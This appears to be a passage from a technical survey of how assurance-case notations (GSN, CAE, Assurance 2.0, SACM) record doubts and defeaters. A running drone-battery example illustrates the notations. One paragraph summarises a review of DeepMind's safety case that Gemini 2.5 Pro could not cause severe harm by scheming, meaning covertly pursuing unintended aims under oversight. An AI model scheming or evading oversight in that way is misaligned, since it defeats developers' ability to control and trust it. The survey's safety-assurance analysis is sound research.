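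The levels are still a matter of judgement. Diemert and colleagues ask authors to explain each rule, but another engineer could reasonably call 300 winter flights "low", since a drone whose battery ran out on 1 flight in 200 would complete them without an event about 22 per cent of the time. It is also not settled how much residual doubt a piece of evidence can have before a rule that relies on it stops applying. Requiring none would be impractical, because real systems nearly always have some, and Diemert and colleagues leave a formal method of calculation to later research.

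### Graydon on the meaning of context

Other researchers made smaller changes to GSN or to the way people use it. Hawkins and colleagues, including Patrick Graydon, had earlier developed a method that separates the safety argument from the confidence argument. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues describe Graydon as an advocate of this separation, but Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, examines the method and finds a problem with its use of context nodes.

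The GSN standard of the time stated that a context node should not contain information that supports a claim. In the method of Hawkins and colleagues, however, attaching a list of hazards as context amounts to claiming that the list is complete and correct. Graydon imagines two people reviewing different parts of a large case. One thinks the context node merely explains the phrase "hazard list", so does not check the list for omissions. The other takes the node as a claim that the list is complete, but assumes the first reviewer has checked it. Nobody checks, so a serious hazard could go unnoticed.

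Graydon proposes allowing context nodes only to explain terms. Each would have the form "X : Y", and a reader would understand the argument as if Y replaced X wherever X occurred. A context node could then be unclear but not false. Anything that could be false would have to go elsewhere in the argument, usually in a goal with its own evidence. In Graydon's revision of the insulin pump example from Hawkins and colleagues, "hazard log contains all credible hazards" is an ordinary goal beside the goals about individual hazards.

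The drone's manufacturer could write the context node "flight : any flight within the limits in the user's manual". It could not use a context node to suggest that the 3,000 tests were typical of such flights. That claim would need to be a goal, which a critic who knew about the mild weather could challenge directly. The proposal removes a place where an author can hide a doubtful claim, perhaps unintentionally, but it adds no symbol for doubt. Graydon found that the proposal covered all the uses of context in the published examples, but notes that there were very few of these.

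### Defeasible logic, automatic checks and hierarchy

*A Supplemental Notation of GSN* (Takai and Kido, 2014) addresses changes to a system that already has an established case. Its notation, based on defeasible logic and argumentation theory, lets an author show explicitly how a change rebuts part of the argument. For example, a new battery supplier for the drone would cast doubt on tests of the old cells. One case study suggested that the notation could make changes easier to manage. The paper also shows that the notation can express a GSN diagram together with a confidence map. In a follow-up, *A Proposal of Construction Method of Defeasible GSN Based on Persona*, Izumikawa and Takai (2015) start from a negative top goal and reach positive claims by contradicting it. Their example is the risks of introducing system assurance.

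Another approach uses software to find the gaps. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues describe a method that Groza and colleagues published in 2015 and applied to software for an uncrewed aircraft. An engineer writes what each item of evidence is supposed to show as a logical formula, and a program checks the formula against a model of the system's possible states and the transitions between them. A second program then uses description logic, a formal language for categories and the relations between them, to find the goals in the GSN diagram that have no verified evidence beneath them.

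This goes further than a search for goals without a solution, because a goal whose evidence fails the check also counts as unsupported. But the result depends on how accurate the model is. A formula such as "the drone always lands before its battery is empty" could be true in every state of a model that leaves out ice, and the goal above it would then appear fully supported.

Also in 2015, Denney and colleagues proposed hierarchical safety cases, or "hicases", which let a reader collapse a group of nodes into one and reopen it when the details matter. According to Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues, the aim was to reduce assurance deficits by making the structure of large arguments easier to understand and by allowing formal analysis. Hicases therefore help with recording doubt only indirectly, because a reviewer who can follow an argument is more likely to notice what is missing from it.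 However, a reviewer who leaves a group closed will not see a weak step inside.

### What reached the GSN standard

Of these ideas, the confidence argument of Hawkins and colleagues can be traced most clearly into the GSN standard. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's 2021 summary of the changes from version 2 to version 3, *Goal Structuring Notation Standard*, lists confidence arguments and dialectic among the main areas of change.

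The dialectic extension resembles the confidence map in that both include objections in the diagram and allow people to object to them in turn. The resemblance doesn't show that SCSC took the idea from eliminative argumentation, since both draw on older work about how people argue. Version 3 lacks the map's more distinctive parts, which are separate nodes for defeaters and inference rules, a mark for an accepted doubt, and the $i|n$ score. It also lacks the confidence levels of Diemert and colleagues, which came out two years later. Their paper describes the scheme using the standard's symbols for patterns, but the scheme is part of eliminative argumentation.

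Version 3 did not adopt Graydon's definition of context either. It lets an author put an assurance claim point on a context node to argue that the document the node refers to is trustworthy, which would be pointless if context could only explain terms. The dialectic extension serves a similar purpose to Takai and Kido's notation, but the summary of changes does not connect the two.

The extensions in version 3 do not include hierarchical nodes, so anyone dividing up a large case in standard GSN has to use modules. The check by Groza and colleagues works on a GSN diagram without adding any symbols, so it did not need to become part of the standard.

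## How do CAE and Assurance 2.0 handle defeaters?

Plain CAE has no symbol for a doubt, so a critic has to state the objection in words. Side-claims give the critic something specific to challenge, because they state what a step depends on. For the drone, a critic could add the claim "the test flights do not represent winter flights" and explain in its text that it counts against the argument. Without that explanation, a reader would probably take the claim for support, because every link in plain CAE leads from something that supports a claim.

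Bloomfield and Rushby had to work around this in 2020, when they proposed Assurance 2.0, a stricter form of CAE. In one diagram they wrote on a claim that it was subject to doubt. In another they drew each doubt as a red claim with a red arrow, meaning that any one of them would defeat the argument above. They expected authors to turn each red claim blue after dealing with it, but a blue claim looks like any other, so a later reader would not know that anyone had doubted it. They also suggested writing a countercase, perhaps with a different team. A countercase is an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim, and one strong defeater is enough for it to succeed.

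Adelard has since added symbols for doubt to its drawing tool, ASCE. According to Adelard's *ASCE 5.1 delivers enhanced functionality, support for GSN v3*, the newer version of CAE has a defeater node and a comment node. Users can hide all defeaters or only those already addressed, and can export defeaters as a table.

### Five kinds of step

Assurance 2.0 allows only five kinds of step, or "blocks", which Bloomfield and Adelard's Kateryna Netkachova had described in 2014:

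- **Concretion** makes a vague claim precise. "The battery is good enough" becomes "the chance that this drone's battery runs out in flight is below 1 in 1,000".
- **Substitution** supports a claim about one thing with a claim about another, as when an engineer argues from a model of the battery to the battery itself.
- **Decomposition** divides a claim into parts, such as one for each component or hazard.
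- **Calculation** works out a figure in one claim from figures in others.
- **Evidence incorporation** turns an item of evidence into a claim about what somebody measured.

Each step needs a written justification and can have a side-claim. If a step divides a claim by hazard, for example, the side-claim would be that the list of hazards is complete.

Evidence takes two steps to reach the main argument. The first leads to a claim about "something measured", for instance that no battery ran out in 3,000 test flights. The second, usually a substitution, leads to a claim about "something useful", such as that the chance of a flat battery is below 1 in 1,000. To judge the second step, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. One way to measure this, from the statistician I. J. Good, is

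$$\log\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \neg C)}$$

where $E$ is the evidence and $C$ is the claim. The result is positive if the evidence favours the claim, zero if it does not discriminate, and negative if it favours the opposite. Suppose that the drone's true chance of a flat battery were either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. A clean run of 3,000 flights would have a probability of about 0.74 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, so it would be about 15 times as likely if the claim were true. Authors need not use numbers, provided they make the comparison.

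The comparison can expose a badly worded claim. "The drone passed 3,000 test flights" could also be true of a drone that failed another 300. Bloomfield and Rushby found this problem in a similar example and added to the claim that the successful tests were consecutive and that there were no other failures.

### Indefeasible confidence

Assurance 2.0 aims for indefeasible confidence. People have it when the case is so well supported, and they have considered objections so thoroughly, that they are confident no remaining doubt could change the decision. They may still have doubts, but they must have identified them and judged them too minor to change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, also use indefeasible confidence as the point at which developers and evaluators can stop.

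In Assurance 2.0, every reasoning step should be deductive, because a gap in the reasoning could hide a safety flaw. A safety case author has to fill the gap or openly accept it as a doubt. Meeting this standard still depends on human judgement, which can be wrong, for instance about whether a hazard analysis is complete.

### The life of a doubt

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives defeaters their own node, a red oval. It can point at any node, including a claim, an item of evidence, the argument node that explains a step, or another defeater. It can't point at a link, but every step has an argument node it can point at instead. In the GSN argument about flying over farmland, a critic had to insert a strategy before objecting that the two goals left out the loss of radio contact. In Assurance 2.0, the critic can attach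 the objection to the existing argument node, or to the side-claim that only the battery and the motors matter.

A new defeater can be as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Bloomfield and colleagues call a defeater with nothing beneath it a doubt. Suppose a reviewer of the drone case attaches the doubt "no test flight took place below freezing" to the side-claim that the test flights are representative. The case then stays open until somebody deals with the doubt.

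An engineer investigates the doubt by building a small argument beneath it, called a subcase. If weather records show that every test took place in mild weather, the defeater is *sustained*. The manufacturer must then change the argument and possibly the drone, for example by flying winter tests, narrowing the claim, or adding a monitor that grounds the drone when the battery gets too cold.

After making the change, the manufacturer can mark the defeater as *addressed*, and the software will treat it as a comment. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend adding a description of the original problem, since the argument that the reviewer objected to no longer exists. Readers may still find this hard to follow, so the manufacturer can instead rewrite the subcase to show why the objection fails against the new argument.

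If the records include several hundred test flights below freezing, the defeater is *refuted*. It no longer affects the case, but it can stay in the diagram for later readers who have the same doubt.

The manufacturer can also accept a defeater as a *residual doubt*, if it gives its reasons in writing. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a system that tolerates two faults. Its designers may have good reason to expect no more than two, but a third is always possible. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, ask authors to consider both how likely it is that they were wrong to accept the doubt and the worst that could follow. They sort the resulting risks into four levels:

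- **Significant** risks are above the threshold for concern, so the author can't accept them.
- **Minor** risks are individually below the threshold but could exceed it together. Ten might be acceptable where a hundred would not be.
- **Manageable** risks are a group of minor ones that stay below the threshold even when added up.
- **Negligible** risks are trivial even in large numbers, such as warnings about the style of a program's code.

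This goes further than a "Res" label on a confidence map, which does not explain why anyone accepted the doubt.

The Assurance 2.0 software treats every step as sound unless a defeater points at it, so a step that reviewers have approved looks the same in the diagram as one that nobody has read. Bloomfield and colleagues considered letting reviewers tick a box on each step they approved, but preferred defeaters because a defeater records the reason for an objection.

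### The propagation rules

Bloomfield and colleagues give every claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. "Unsupported" means that the argument has not settled the matter. The values start at the ends of the branches and pass upwards according to these rules:

| Part of the argument | Value |
|---|---|
| Assumption | True |
| Claim with nothing beneath it | Unsupported |
| Claim supported by a separate case | The value of that case's top claim, or unsupported if it has none yet |
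| Claim about what somebody measured | True if the evidence is present, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim about what the measurement shows | If the measured claim and any side-claim are true: true for strongly favourable evidence, unsupported for neutral evidence, false for strongly unfavourable evidence. Otherwise unsupported |
| Any other claim that rests on narrower claims | True if all of them and any side-claim are true, otherwise unsupported |
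| Claim that rests on alternatives (a disjunctive decomposition) | True if at least one alternative and any side-claim are true, otherwise unsupported |
| Defeater accepted as a residual doubt | False |
| Target of an ordinary defeater | Unaffected if the defeater is false, otherwise unsupported |
| Target of an exact defeater | The opposite of the defeater's value, or unsupported if the defeater is unsupported |

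Evidence and argument nodes have no value of their own, so a defeater that points at one affects the claim directly above it. A defeater also overrides any support the claim already has. This means that even a claim with excellent evidence becomes unsupported as soon as somebody attaches a doubt to it, before anyone has investigated.

Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish these values from soundness. The rules show which claims follow if every step is good, but only people can judge whether a step is good. A reviewer who thinks a step is bad attaches a defeater, and the software then computes the consequences.

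### Why a true defeater does not make its target false

An ordinary defeater only needs to cast doubt on its target. For example, "No test flight took place below freezing" may be true of a drone that could still perform well in winter. The software does not interpret the text of either claim, and whoever drew the defeater has to judge that it bears on the target. The software can therefore safely mark the target as unsupported at most.

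The drawback is that an unsupported claim may have a confirmed defeater or one that nobody has looked into. A reader has to check the defeater's value to find out which. The main argument needs to change if the defeater is true, but if the defeater is unsupported, somebody needs to finish investigating it.

A false claim does not make the claim above it false either. Each step in Assurance 2.0 has the form

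$$(\text{side-claim}\land\text{narrower claims})\Rightarrow\text{broader claim}$$

which leaves open what happens when the left-hand side is false. To conclude that the broader claim must be false too is a fallacy called denying the antecedent. A drone whose battery sometimes runs out may still be safe because it has a parachute. OntoGSN's rule that a false assumption makes a goal "not true" involves the same fallacy if a reader takes "not true" to mean false.

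*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies Assurance 2.0 to Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. One premise was that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind concluded that an AI under similar oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so. The review challenges the premise with the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers and nobody involved needed stealth. If the premise is false, the conclusion about AI loses its support, but it could still be true for another reason.

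### Exact defeaters

An exact defeater states the direct opposite of its target, so if one is false, the other must be true. It is a step in the argument. Ordinary defeaters, which Bloomfield and colleagues call "exploratory", are comments on the argument from outside it.

The software can't detect whether two sentences in ordinary English are exact opposites, so the author has to select this option. The target should have no support of its own. If it does, the software ignores that support and shows this in the diagram.

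Exact defeaters let authors use eliminative argumentation inside Assurance 2.0. An author can attach the defeater "the system is unsafe" to the claim "the system is safe" and try to refute the defeater. These arguments often use disjunctive decomposition, because a system can be unsafe for any one of several reasons.

Disjunctive decomposition is risky in ordinary positive arguments. Suppose a system is safe as long as either of two subsystems, A or B, works. If the case's author could choose to argue either "A works" or "B works", they might cover only A, although nobody knows in advance which will work. Bloomfield and colleagues want the author to show that the system is safe when A works alone, when B works alone, and when both work, since they might interfere with each other.

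### The electric light example

Their main example is an electrician who has just installed a light. The claim "the light is OK" rests on separate claims that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK. A side-claim is that nothing else needs to be considered. All four claims have good support, so the light is OK.

A reviewer then attaches an ordinary defeater to the side-claim, objecting that the three claims are not enough because the bulb, the switch or the wiring might work now but fail soon. Somebody answers the part about the bulb with an exact defeater, "the bulb has a long life". This holds if the bulb is an LED or is labelled as good for 10,000 hours. The evidence shows that it is an LED.

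The table works through the values from the bottom of the argument to the top.

| Claim | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The bulb is an LED | True | The evidence is present |
| The label promises 10,000 hours | Unsupported | Nobody has supplied a label |
| The bulb has a long life (exact defeater) | True | One alternative is enough |
| The bulb is OK now but wears out | False | The exact defeater against it is true |
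| The switch is OK now but soon fails | Unsupported | There is nothing beneath it |
| The wiring is OK now but soon fails | Unsupported | There is nothing beneath it |
| The three claims are not enough (ordinary defeater) | Unsupported | None of the three failures is true |
| Nothing else needs to be considered (side-claim) | Unsupported | The defeater overrides its support |
| The light is OK | Unsupported | Its side-claim is not true |

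The bulb, the switch and the wiring are still OK, but the top claim has lost its support because nobody has shown that the switch and the wiring will last. Bloomfield and colleagues would revise the claim to say that the light works and will go on working for a stated time. They would add claims about future failures to the main argument, then mark the defeater as addressed.

Suppose instead that the electrician proves that the switch and the wiring will last too. All three failure claims are then false, but under the published rules the defeater is unsupported rather than false, because a disjunctive decomposition can make a claim true or unsupported but never false. This is partly reasonable, since the light might fail in a fourth way. But it is a problem for eliminative argumentation, because an author who refutes every listed reason for thinking that the light is faulty still can't establish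 that it is OK.

The author can avoid this by attaching an exact defeater directly to the claim that needs refuting. In this example the defeater could be "the three claims are enough", which would need its own argument that the list of possible failures is complete.

### The three drone defeaters

In Assurance 2.0 the drone argument could have three claims. The top claim is that the chance of a flat battery is below 1 in 1,000. It rests on a measured claim that no battery ran out in 3,000 test flights, and the log is the evidence for this. The side-claim is that the test flights are representative, which the manufacturer assumes for now. The next table shows the effect of each defeater when a reviewer adds it separately and proves it true.

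| Defeater | Points at | Measured claim | Side-claim | Top claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | True | True | True |
| "Customers' batteries run out on more than 1 flight in 1,000" | Top claim | True | True | Unsupported |
| "The gauges on the test drones read too high" | Test log | Unsupported | True | Unsupported |
| "No test flight took place below freezing" | Side-claim | True | Unsupported | Unsupported |

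The top claim gets the same value each time, but an engineer can tell from the other columns where to start. Resolving the gauge defeater requires a new log, and resolving the weather defeater requires new flights. If the manufacturer had left out the side-claim, the reviewer could have pointed the weather defeater at the argument node instead, and only the top claim would have lost its support.

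The operator's log of 5 flat batteries in 1,000 flights is strong evidence that the manufacturer's claim is false, but under the rules an ordinary defeater can only make the claim unsupported. If the reviewer instead drew an exact defeater, "the chance is 1 in 1,000 or higher", the software would mark the top claim false but ignore the 3,000 test flights. The same log can therefore give the claim different values, depending on which kind of defeater the reviewer chooses.

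The type of defeater also matters when answering another defeater. Suppose nobody has yet supported the weather defeater, and an engineer finds records of several hundred test flights below freezing. The engineer can attach "some test flights took place below freezing" as an exact defeater. This makes the weather defeater false, and the side-claim and the top claim become true again. An ordinary defeater would not restore them, because it would only make the weather defeater unsupported, and an unsupported defeater still takes away the side-claim's support.

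### Translation into answer set programming

Answer set programming is a way of writing facts and rules so that a computer can work out what follows from them. Its advantage here is that its two kinds of "not" distinguish a claim that is proved false from one that can't be proved either way, which corresponds to "unsupported".

The drone argument with the weather defeater and the engineer's reply could look like this:

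```
top_claim :- measured_claim, representative.
measured_claim :- test_log_present.
representative :- -no_freezing_flight.
-no_freezing_flight :- freezing_flight.
test_log_present.
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and the minus sign marks a statement as false. The third line means that the test flights are representative if the weather defeater is false. The last line is a fact. The program can't prove the top claim until the engineer adds the line `freezing_flight.`, because nothing yet establishes that there was a freezing flight.

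Bloomfield and colleagues use s(CASP), a program that starts from a question and works backwards to the facts needed to answer it. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) uses it to check an assurance case for ArduCopter, open-source software that flies drones. The person writing the case first describes each claim as a property of an object in an environment. In "ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment", for example, the object is the software and the property is fitness for purpose. A language model can suggest these descriptions, though Murugesan and colleagues call this help limited. ASCE then exports the whole case as a logic program.

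A user can then ask s(CASP) to prove the top claim. If it can't, the user asks for a proof of the opposite, and the answer lists any unresolved defeaters that stand in the way. The other checks look for problems that nobody has yet recorded as a defeater:

- **Consistency.** Does the case say both that something has no vulnerabilities and that it has residual security risks?
- **Adequacy.** Does a claim have everything it needs? The ArduCopter case had to show that the software does what its designers intended, that it is correct, and that it has no harmful side effects.
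- **Completeness.** Do all objects of one type have a certain property? In one example, the software reports that nobody has shown the security assessment to be finished.
- **Correct use of theories.** A theory is a ready-made piece of argument on a standard topic, such as statistical testing. The software checks that the author has supplied everything the theory requires and has not combined theories that conflict.

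Apart from the search for unresolved defeaters, these checks work only if somebody has written down what to look for. For the drone, an engineer could list "mild" and "freezing" as types of weather and require test flights in each. The completeness check would then detect that winter flights were missing, but it would not detect the problem with ice unless "icing" was also on the list.

Theories can contain lists of common defeaters. In *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance*, Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues require anyone who uses a theory to refute each of its defeaters or justify accepting the risk. If a theory of statistical testing listed the defeater that tests may not resemble real use, every manufacturer using the theory would have to address it.

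Their software can also add a defeater automatically. In a demonstration, a programmer made some code depend on log4j, a software library with a known security flaw. An analysis program detected that a security property no longer held, and the software generated a defeater and attached it to the relevant claim.

### Does the software apply the rules yet?

The software for Assurance 2.0 is Clarissa, which Honeywell, Adelard, SRI International and the University of Texas at Dallas built on top of ASCE. In May 2024, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that Clarissa did not yet support reasoning with refutations, so it could not determine when a claim was false. Without this support, it lacked much of what makes the rules useful, including exact defeaters.

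The gap seems to have closed within a few months. In September 2024, Varadarajan and colleagues published the rules as a logic program and listed refutations among Clarissa's advantages over competing tools. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a "validity plugin" that uses this method to evaluate arguments with defeaters. It shows which defeaters are refuted, which are still active and which parts of the argument they affect.

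In September 2026, a web page by Bloomfield and Rushby still listed defeaters and logical assessment among Clarissa's features and said that Adelard supplies the software. Adelard describes ways to add, hide and export defeaters in the commercial release ASCE 5.1, but doesn't mention working out their effects automatically, so buyers should check which version they are getting.

### Comparison with GSN's dialectic extension

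Bloomfield and colleagues think their defeaters and GSN's dialectic extension serve very similar purposes. They see these main differences:

| | GSN dialectic extension | Assurance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| How a critic objects | A special arrow from an ordinary node | A special node |
| What the critic can target | Nodes and arrows | Nodes |
| Values | True or refuted | True, false or unsupported |
| Exact opposites | No separate symbol | Exact defeaters |
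| How far a defeat spreads | Experts decide | Fixed rules |

They conclude that Assurance 2.0 strikes "the best balance of utility and rigor". They designed the method and helped build its software, so they are hardly neutral. But Adelard also sells support for GSN's dialectic extension, so it can profit from either notation.

The comparison of values is slightly unfair to GSN, because SCSC treats the target of an unfinished challenge as only in doubt, which is close to "unsupported". But GSN has no symbol for this status, so a reader may not be able to see it in the diagram.

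There is a good case for GSN's looser treatment. Fixed rules work best when every step is deductive, but *CoDefeater* (2024) describes assurance arguments as typically inductive. An engineer with an existing GSN case would have to rewrite many of its steps before the rules gave meaningful results. Even the small drone argument, which needs only a rectangle, a circle and an arrow in GSN, needs an argument node for each step and two more claims in Assurance 2.0.

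The rules also treat every doubt alike. In SCSC's example of a goal with three supporting goals, experts decided that losing one made the higher goal weaker but still valid. Assurance 2.0 has no value for "weaker", so the higher claim would become unsupported. The infusion pump review by Jarzębowicz and Wardziński produced 127 defeaters, and under these rules a single unanswered one could leave the top claim unsupported. In that case, the top claim's status would not change as the team resolved the other 126.

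Bloomfield and colleagues accept in a footnote that any rule for spreading doubt is open to dispute, and that doubt could reasonably spread downwards as well. For instance, if the manufacturer had chosen the wrong definition of a flat battery near the top of its argument, all the work beneath it might address the wrong claim. Their rules would show no problem in that work.

They defend the rules as a way to check whether an argument is valid and, if it isn't, to find the parts that most likely need work. A finished case should have no active defeaters, so its top claim should be unsupported only while people are still working on it. This is a fair answer for large cases, where an engineer who changes one claim may not notice everything that depends on it. The drone argument is small enough for an engineer to see the consequences without software.

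## How does SACM record counter-evidence and defeated claims?

In SACM, a critic writes an objection as an ordinary claim or refers to a document, rather than using a special defeater node like the red oval in Assurance 2.0. The critic then connects it to the argument with a link that counts against its target, and the author can mark the target as "defeated". This type of link and the defeated state each have a fixed name in the data, so software can search for them.

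The formal version of the standard is 2.3, which OMG adopted in October 2023. According to OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026), a beta of version 2.4 followed in September 2026 for information only, and anyone seeking to comply should still use 2.3. The 2.4 drafts treat doubt quite differently from 2.3.

### The six states of an assertion

In version 2.3, OMG's *SACM Argumentation Metamodel* uses "assertion" for both claims and the links between parts of an argument. Every assertion has exactly one of six states:

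- **asserted** is the default. The author puts the statement forward and readers can expect support for it.
- **needsSupport** means that the author still has to provide further argument or evidence.
- **assumed** means that the author takes the statement to be true without supporting it.
- **axiomatic** means that the author considers the statement true in itself, so that it needs no support.
- **defeated** means that counter-evidence or a counter-argument has defeated the statement.
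- **asCited** means that the assertion repeats one from elsewhere and takes its state from there.

For the drone, the claim "the test flights are representative" could be assumed, and "a battery is flat when it can no longer power the motors" could be axiomatic because it only defines a term.

The asCited state allows limited propagation. Suppose the argument about flying over farmland cites the battery claim from a separate file. If somebody marks the original as defeated, the citation becomes defeated too. OMG's definition of an inference has no similar rule, so a broader claim that depends on the battery claim keeps its state until a person changes it.

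An assertion can have only one state, so a new state erases the old one. If a critic defeats the assumption that the test flights are representative, the data no longer shows that this claim was an assumption. A later reader might want to know that, because the manufacturer never had any evidence for the claim.

It is also unclear whether a defeated claim is false. Wei and colleagues say that counter-evidence or argument has "invalidated" the truth of the assertion, which could describe a battery claim that is wrong or one that has only lost its support. Assurance 2.0 has separate values for these two cases.

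### Counter-evidence and claims about claims

Every link in SACM has a setting called isCounter, which is normally false. If an author sets it to true on an AssertedEvidence link, the linked document counts against the claim instead of for it. If it is true on an AssertedInference link, one claim counts against another. OMG classes links as assertions, so this kind of counter-inference can also point at a link.

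In version 2.3, adding a counter link and marking its target as defeated are separate actions. OMG illustrates this with a claim, G9, that has counter-evidence, E3. The author draws the counter link and then also declares G9 defeated. A team could use the separation to show how far it has got with an objection:

| State of the counter link | State of its target | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|
| asserted | asserted | Somebody has objected, and nobody has settled the matter |
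| asserted | defeated | The team agrees with the objection |
| defeated | asserted | The team has refuted the objection |

With this convention, a program could list every objection that still needs an answer, but a team would have to agree on the convention. SACM also has no state for an accepted doubt, so if a manager accepted a doubt and approved the drone anyway, the data would look the same as if nobody had settled the matter. An author could record the manager's name and reasons in a note or a "tagged value" (a label paired with its content), which Wei and colleagues describe as a way to extend SACM. However, another company's tool could not interpret a home-made label, and the standard's main purpose is to let tools exchange cases.

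SACM's other way to comment on an argument is the metaClaim link, which connects an assertion to a claim about it. For instance, "the test log is adequate evidence" could be a metaClaim about the link from the log to the battery claim. A metaClaim is similar to an assurance claim point in GSN, but it can be about a claim as well as a link.

A metaClaim can express either confidence or doubt. "Two laboratories checked this figure" and "nobody has checked this figure" would attach to an assertion through the same kind of link, and neither would change the assertion's state. A program would have to interpret the text to tell them apart.

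### The symbols

The symbols come from work by Selviandro and colleagues, and OMG's *Concrete Syntax (Graphical Notations) for the Argumentation Metamodel* lists them for version 2.3. A defeated claim is drawn as a rectangle with a cross, much like a defeated goal in GSN. A metaClaim goes to the left or right of the assertion it is about.

Each link has a black dot in the middle. Plain lines run from the source claims or documents to the dot, and a line with an arrowhead or a small square runs from the dot to the target. Any marks for the link's state or for isCounter go on the line between the dot and the target. For example, Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues describe a defeated context link as a line with a solid square near one end and a cross at its centre.

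The dot makes it easier to object to an inference from several claims. In the farmland argument, the battery claim and the motor claim can lead to the same dot. A critic who thinks the two together are not enough to support the conclusion can point a counter-inference at the dot. In GSN, the critic would first have to insert a strategy.

All five types of link use the same dot, so a reader has to work out the type from the end of the line and the shapes it connects. In *ArgumentReasoning Connection to AssertedInference is Underspecified in SACM v2.3*, David A. Wheeler of the Linux Foundation reports a more serious ambiguity: authors are evidently meant to attach an explanation to the dot, but OMG never defines what the connecting line means. The explanation could be a premise of the argument or only a comment on it. A critic needs to know which, because the argument may survive without a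 comment but not without a premise. The issue is still open for the 2.4 beta.

### The drone defeaters as SACM data

The listing shows the drone argument in SACM 2.3 after a team has agreed with all three objections. The data is simplified and the labels are invented. Each entry ends with the state of its assertion.

```
The manufacturer's argument
C1  Claim: "The chance that this drone's battery runs out
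    in flight is below 1 in 1,000"                    [defeated]
A1  ArtifactReference: log of 3,000 test flights
E1  AssertedEvidence: A1 to C1                        [defeated]

Operator's log (rebutting)
A2  ArtifactReference: log of 1,000 flights, 5 flat batteries
E2  AssertedEvidence: A2 to C1, isCounter = true      [asserted]

Miscalibrated gauge (undermining)
C2  Claim: "The gauges on the test drones read too
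    high"                                             [asserted]
A3  ArtifactReference: calibration report
E3  AssertedEvidence: A3 to C2                        [asserted]
I1  AssertedInference: C2 to E1, isCounter = true     [asserted]

Tests only in mild weather (undercutting)
C3  Claim: "The test flights do not represent winter
    flights"                                          [asserted]
A4  ArtifactReference: weather records
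E4  AssertedEvidence: A4 to C3                        [asserted]
I2  AssertedInference: C3 to E1, isCounter = true     [asserted]
```

The operator's log counts directly against the manufacturer's claim, so it is easy to recognise as a rebutting defeater. The other two both count against E1, the link from the test log to the claim, so they can be told apart only by their wording.

### Can the evidence itself be defeated?

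SACM 2.3 does not allow the test log to be marked as defeated when the gauge turns out to be faulty, though a critic can do this in GSN. Only assertions can have states or metaClaims, and an ArtifactReference is not an assertion. This is logically reasonable, since a reference to a document is neither true nor false, although the document may contain false statements.

A critic can still object to the log directly. SACM has a link called AssertedArtifactSupport, which records that one document supports another, and its counter version could record that the calibration report counts against the test log. But the log would have no state to show whether the objection succeeded. OMG also warns that a link between documents can be ambiguous, and suggests stating the relevant claims from each document and linking those instead.

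The critic can't direct the *claim* about the gauges against the log under OMG's text, which describes an inference as leading to another assertion. However, Wheeler found that a machine-readable profile of SACM from May 2022 lets an inference lead to any building block of the argument, including a document reference such as the log. A tool based on that profile could accept a file that a tool based on the text would reject.

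Following OMG's suggestion about documents solves most of the problem. The author adds the claim "no battery ran out in 3,000 test flights" between the log and the manufacturer's claim. The faulty gauge then defeats the link from the log to the new claim, and the mild weather defeats the inference from the new claim to the manufacturer's, so the two objections have different targets, as they do in Assurance 2.0. However, if the author did not include this claim from the start, somebody has to restructure the argument.

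Marking links instead of documents also lets an engineer question a document's support for one claim without questioning its support for others. The same test log might support claims about battery life, motor temperature and flight time. The faulty gauge is a reason to distrust what the log shows about batteries, but probably not what it shows about motor temperature. If a fault such as missing pages affects the whole log, though, the engineer has to mark each link separately, and could overlook one when the log supports dozens of claims.

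### What gets lost when converting GSN and CAE?

SACM 2.3 has no rules for converting GSN or CAE, only links to other websites. SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* maps an ordinary goal to an asserted claim, an undeveloped goal to a claim that needs support, an assumption to an assumed claim and a justification to an axiomatic claim. SCSC wrote these rules for SACM 2.1, and they do not cover Challenges arrows or crosses.

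SCSC's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021) excludes counter-evidence and defeated claims. It came out in July, two months after the dialectic extension, but describes the previous version of GSN. It requires isCounter to be false on the ordinary GSN links and gives every assertion the state "asserted". A tool that enforced these rules could not store a challenge as a counter link or a defeated goal as a defeated claim.

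A developer could write the missing rules. The obvious approach is to turn a Challenges arrow into a counter link and a cross into the state "defeated", but this does not always work in version 2.3:

| In GSN | Closest equivalent in SACM 2.3 | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge from a solution to a goal | Counter AssertedEvidence | Little |
| Challenge from a goal to an arrow | Counter AssertedInference | Little |
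| Challenge from a goal to a solution | Counter AssertedInference to the link from the evidence | That the objection was to the evidence |
| Cross on a goal or an arrow | State "defeated" | Any earlier state, such as "needsSupport" |
| Cross on a solution | None, except a defeated link from the evidence | The mark on the evidence |
| Cross on a strategy | Defeated AssertedInference | The mark on the explanation |

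SCSC's existing rules also lose some information about unfinished work. The rule for strategies drops the undeveloped mark. The rule for goals has no case for a goal that is both undeveloped and part of a template, so such a goal becomes an ordinary asserted claim.

The conversion can also change what an argument means. In GSN, two SupportedBy arrows from one goal form a single inference, but SCSC's rules turn each arrow between goals into its own AssertedInference. In SACM, an inference from one claim to another means that if the first is true, so is the second. After conversion, a good battery alone would therefore imply that the drone is safe over farmland, and so would good motors alone. Inserting a strategy avoids this, because the rule for strategies combines the goals beneath it into one inference.

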